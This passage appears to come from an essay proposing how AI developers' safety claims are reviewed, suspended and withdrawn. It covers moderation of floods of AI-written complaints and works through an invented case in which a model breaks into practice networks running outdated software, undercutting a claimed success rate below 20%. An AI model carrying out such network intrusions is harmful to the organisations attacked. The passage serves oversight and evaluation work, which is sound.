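Journals usually retract papers slowly, because a retraction damages the authors' reputations and editors want to be sure. Safety claims need to be retracted faster, since people may be relying on them to keep using the model. A claim should be retracted once the evidence no longer supports it, even if critics haven't proved that the model is dangerous.

The developer should suspend a claim as soon as it accepts a critical issue or the reviewers uphold one. A suspended claim would stay visible with a warning, much like a paper under an expression of concern, and the developer could not cite it to justify new uses of the model. The developer would then have 30 days to supply new evidence, narrow the claim or withdraw it. If a significant issue is overdue, the claim should carry a warning but not be suspended, because the fault may not affect the main conclusion.

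A developer that withdraws a safety claim doesn't always have to withdraw the model, because a different safeguard might still keep it safe. But if the release depended on that claim, the developer should restrict the relevant abilities until it has another argument that they are safe. Withdrawn claims should stay in the log with the reason for their withdrawal, because a developer that deleted them could later repeat the mistake without anyone noticing.

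### Floods of weak complaints

Automated criticism is older than today's AI models. In 2016 a program called statcheck began posting to PubPeer the results of its statistical checks on thousands of psychology papers. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós discarded 13% of the posts they collected because bots had written them. Language models make the problem worse because they can write long, specific and plausible complaints that take an expert time to refute.

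A ban on AI-written comments would be hard to enforce, and it would exclude useful ones, since AI reviewers find errors that people miss. Moderators could instead make weak complaints quick to reject. Software could reject comments that don't name a claim, group those that describe the same fault, and rerun any test that a commenter supplies. Moderators could limit a new account to three open complaints at a time, and raise the limit once they had accepted some. People can open several accounts, so the limit would slow a determined spammer but not stop one.

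When a batch of complaints is large, moderators could check a random sample. Suppose somebody submits 500 AI-written complaints, each of which takes 20 minutes to assess. Checking them all would take about 167 hours, while checking 30 would take 10. If at least a tenth of the batch were valid, the chance of finding no valid complaint among the 30 would be at most about 4% (0.9³⁰). If none of the 30 is valid, the moderators could return the batch and invite the sender to submit the ten strongest complaints. Sampling might miss a few good complaints, so any report of severe harm that includes steps for reproducing it should skip the sampling.

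Moderators also need supervision, because they could use the number of weak complaints as an excuse to ignore good ones. They should publish how many comments they received, rejected and turned into issues, give a short reason for each rejection, and let commenters appeal to a second moderator.

### One issue from first comment to closure

The invented review in the one-page template left a significant issue open: none of the 40 tasks behind the claim of a success rate below 20% involved outdated software. The developer had promised to run ten more by May 1. The table shows the log entries for that issue after the model's release.

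| Date | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April 5 | An anonymous commenter reports that the model broke into four of five practice networks with outdated software, and sends the exact commands confidentially | Received |
| April 7 | A moderator links the comment to the reviewers' open issue and logs it as number 14; the head of security must reply by April 21 | Open, significant |
| April 20 | The developer replies that the practice networks were unrealistic and that the ten tasks will settle the matter | Disputed |
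| May 1 | The model solves six of ten tasks that the reviewers drew | Disputed |
| May 4 | The reviewers uphold the issue; the developer limits the model's network tools to vetted security professionals | Upheld, critical; claim suspended |
| May 18 | The developer withdraws the claim and publishes a new one about a safeguard that blocks such attacks | Claim withdrawn; safeguard unverified |
| June 8 | With the safeguard on, the model refuses all 40 new tasks that the reviewers give it | Closed; safeguard verified |

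The model had solved 4 of the original 40 tasks, or 10%. If a quarter of small companies run outdated software, the best estimate of its overall success rate after May 1 is

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 60% = 22.5%,

which is above the 20% in the claim. Ten tasks are too few to be sure. If the true success rate against outdated software were below 50%, the overall rate would still be under 20%. The reviewers therefore couldn't say that the claim was false on May 4, but they could say that the evidence no longer supported it, which was enough to suspend it. The developer could have tried to rescue the claim with more tests. Instead it added a safeguard, which made the model safer to use but didn't make the original statement about its abilities true, so that claim stayed withdrawn after the issue closed.
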